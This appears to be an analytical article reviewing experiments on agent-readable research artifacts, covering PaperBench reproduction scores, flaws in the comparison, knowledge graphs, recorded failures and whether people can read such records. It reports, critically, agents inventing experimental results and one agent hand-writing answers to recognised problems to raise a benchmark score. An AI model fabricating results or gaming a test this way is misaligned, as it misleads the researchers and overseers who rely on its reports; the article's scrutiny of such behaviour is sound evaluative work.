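The second test covered 15 PaperBench papers with public code. The team set ten tasks per paper, graded against 1,743 requirements from PaperBench's rubrics. An agent running Sonnet 4.6 got either the ARA alone or the paper and code. Opus 4.6 then judged whether each requirement was met in full, in part or not at all, without knowing which materials the agent had used. Medium tasks counted double and hard ones triple.

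| Tasks | Paper and code | ARA |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 80.2% | 85.1% |
| 49 medium | 62.9% | 68.5% |
| 51 hard | 46.0% | 54.5% |
| Weighted total | 57.4% | 64.4% |

These percentages are shares of the available points, so 64.4% does not mean that agents reproduced 64.4% of the papers.

Liu's team counts 8 wins, 5 ties and 2 losses for the ARA, but its detailed results don't quite match. The text reports a 6.1-point gain for the ARA on a paper labelled ftrl, while the score table shows a 5.8-point loss. By the table, the count is 7 wins, 5 ties and 3 losses. The table's 15 pairs of scores average 61.6% and 56.0%, a gap of 5.6 points rather than the reported 7, perhaps because the headline figures weight the papers differently. The team reports a p-value of 0.028 from a Wilcoxon test, which compares paired scores. The same test on the table's scores gives about 0.12, so the gap could be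 due to chance.

The team also changed some ARAs while testing them, according to the project's own ARA. One session note records that, for one paper, a version with pseudocode completed one of ten tasks and a version with real code completed all ten. After the baseline won on another paper, the team planned to move the hyperparameters to a more prominent file and run the test again. The published scores for that paper match the first attempt, so the second may not have counted. Still, the team could improve an ARA after seeing how it performed, while the paper and code stayed the same.

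One of the largest gains came on a paper labelled fre. The agent with the ARA rewrote the program in PyTorch, which cut its GPU memory use from 30.8 to 1.8 gigabytes, and trained 17 models. The other agent struggled to set up the paper's software and made only three training attempts before its budget ran out. A working container image might have closed much of that gap.

Structured evidence did not stop an agent from inventing results. In one ARA run, the agent reported identical accuracies for every configuration of an experiment, and the judge concluded that it had made them up. Agents also invented results in two of the 15 runs with the paper and code. A difference of one run is too small to show that ARAs discourage fabrication, and the judge may have missed other cases, as ReproBridge's AI auditors did.

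The team presents this experiment as its test of the Seal's Level 3. But that level requires the tester to hide the `evidence` folder, and these agents could read it.

### Added information and better format

A more basic problem with the comparison was that Liu's team compiled the PaperBench ARAs from the papers, the code and the expert rubrics, then graded the agents on requirements from the same rubrics. The baseline agents never saw the rubrics. If a paper omitted a learning rate that the rubric included, the compiler could copy it into the ARA, and the judge could later check for that value.

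The 7-point gain therefore combines the effects of the format and the extra information. The experiment cannot separate them, but several results suggest that the extra information accounts for much of the gain. The gain was largest on hard tasks, which depend most on details that papers omit. Two papers whose public code included runnable training scripts ended in ties. In the question test, the gain on PaperBench papers was 24.8 points for detailed settings, which the rubrics often supply, and 6.9 points for facts stated in the papers.

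A fairer test would add a third group of agents with the paper, the code and the rubric's details in an ordinary text file. This group's lead over the baseline would measure the effect of the extra information, and the ARA group's lead over it would measure the effect of the format. Compiling the ARAs again without the rubrics would also make the test fairer.

The team can reasonably reply that the rubrics stand in for what authors know but don't write down. An author who kept an ARA during the research could record the same details. But no author knows in advance which details a grader will check, so a real ARA would probably help less than one built from rubrics. ReproBridge built its artifacts without rubrics and still raised success rates. It also repaired the code and ran the experiments, so its gain doesn't show the effect of format alone either.

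### Executable knowledge graphs

An earlier project, *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), gives agents an executable knowledge graph, which links papers, techniques and working code. For each paper that an agent has to replicate, an AI model identifies the main techniques and collects about ten related papers with public code. It extracts the code for each technique, adds a test and debugs the code until it runs. It drops any technique for which it finds no code. The pipeline excludes the target paper's own code, so agents that use the graph are reimplementing the paper.

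The team tested the graph on five PaperBench papers, using a version of the benchmark that grades the code without running the experiments. The largest average gain was 10.9 points, from 42.3% to 53.2%. The effect varied widely between papers, with one simple agent gaining 24.3 points on a paper about training language models and losing 0.2 on another. Each score was the best of three attempts, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

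The team then removed one part of the graph at a time. The average score fell by 4.6 points without the code, 2.1 without the overview of the paper and 1.1 without the descriptions of techniques. When the team had a model rewrite the code neatly without checking its relevance, agents followed code that looked right but did something different from what the paper needed. A tidy format can therefore do harm if the contents are wrong, as in the ARA with the swapped headings.

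### When recorded failures help

Agents in the reproduction test did not receive the `trace` folder. Liu's team tested its value on five RE-Bench tasks, in which an agent tries to improve on a working official solution. One agent got the AI-written paper, and the other got an ARA that included dead ends and partial successes from roughly 20 earlier agent runs per task. The team removed every earlier attempt that had beaten the official solution so that the second agent could not copy one. Both agents ran Sonnet 4.6 for up to eight hours and $50 per task.

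The agent with the ARA made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks and finished ahead on three. In one of these, the agents had to repair a language model whose table of word representations had been scrambled. After 19 minutes, the agent with the paper tried to work out the original order. It gave up, then tried again more than five hours later. The ARA listed that approach as a dead end, and the agent that had it never tried the approach.

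Another win is more doubtful. The task was to write a program that gets an older model, GPT-3.5, to solve 165 programming problems. Following a tip in the ARA, the agent wrote solutions by hand for problems its program could recognise, and had solved 78 after four and a half hours. The other agent had solved 39 at a similar point and reached 68 after discovering the same trick near the end. Hand-written answers raise the score without making the program better at new problems, so the ARA's tip was a shortcut.

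On the other two tasks, the recorded attempts seem to have held the agent back. One task was to speed up a GPU routine. The agent with the ARA matched the official score within 11 minutes, then kept to the design that the ARA recommended. The agent with the paper stored the input as smaller numbers, which the ARA didn't suggest, and overtook the agent with the ARA. The other task was to train a language model without several standard components. The agent with the ARA tried every alternative in its notes, while the agent with the paper spent the whole session tuning one design.

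When the team repeated these two tasks with the older Sonnet 4.5, the agent with the ARA won both. This suggests that a list of earlier attempts helps a weaker model and can limit a stronger one. ReproBridge's artifacts also helped the strongest model least. But each result comes from a single run, and another run could produce a different winner.

The team suggests labelling each failure with the model that produced it, so that a newer model can decide whether to try again. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite these experiments when they warn agents against trusting earlier results too readily. They add that a failed experiment may be due to a contaminated sample or a subtle mistake in the method.

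### Whether people can read the records

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind support agent-native artifacts but worry that people may be unable to read such long records. Experts who cannot follow the record cannot oversee the research properly, which matters most in sensitive fields. The ARA for the scrambled language model, for example, had 22 files and 5,887 lines, while the paper-style description had 134 lines.

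To fix this, they suggest separating how scientists store knowledge from how they present it. Agents would write readable papers from the stored record and save fixed versions of the important ones, so that people could cite and discuss them. Liu's team has a similar plan and would also let readers ask for slides, a video or a conversation. *Agentic Publication Protocol* (2026) proposes that authors release, for each paper, an AI agent that readers could question.

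All of these plans make the reader rely on an agent's account. A paper written from the ARA with the swapped headings would repeat the mistake in fluent prose. Readers could still check the original files, which are mostly plain text, but few would read thousands of lines to confirm one number.

Automatic checks could reduce how much people have to read. He and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Natural Language*, point out that an ARA can store both an improvement and a later experiment in which it disappeared, without recording how the two are related. Their language, Lara, lets authors state that relationship formally. A program then reports whether the support for a claim stands, has been overturned, is in dispute or is incomplete. A person still has to check whether the formal statement means the same as the sentence it represents and whether the measurements are accurate, because the program cannot.

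None of these projects tested how well people understand the records. Liu's team left the human stage of its review process out of its experiments. In the ARATest study, AI agents reviewed the rules and traced the errors, and the only people who confirmed any finding were the researchers who wrote the two papers with mistakes.
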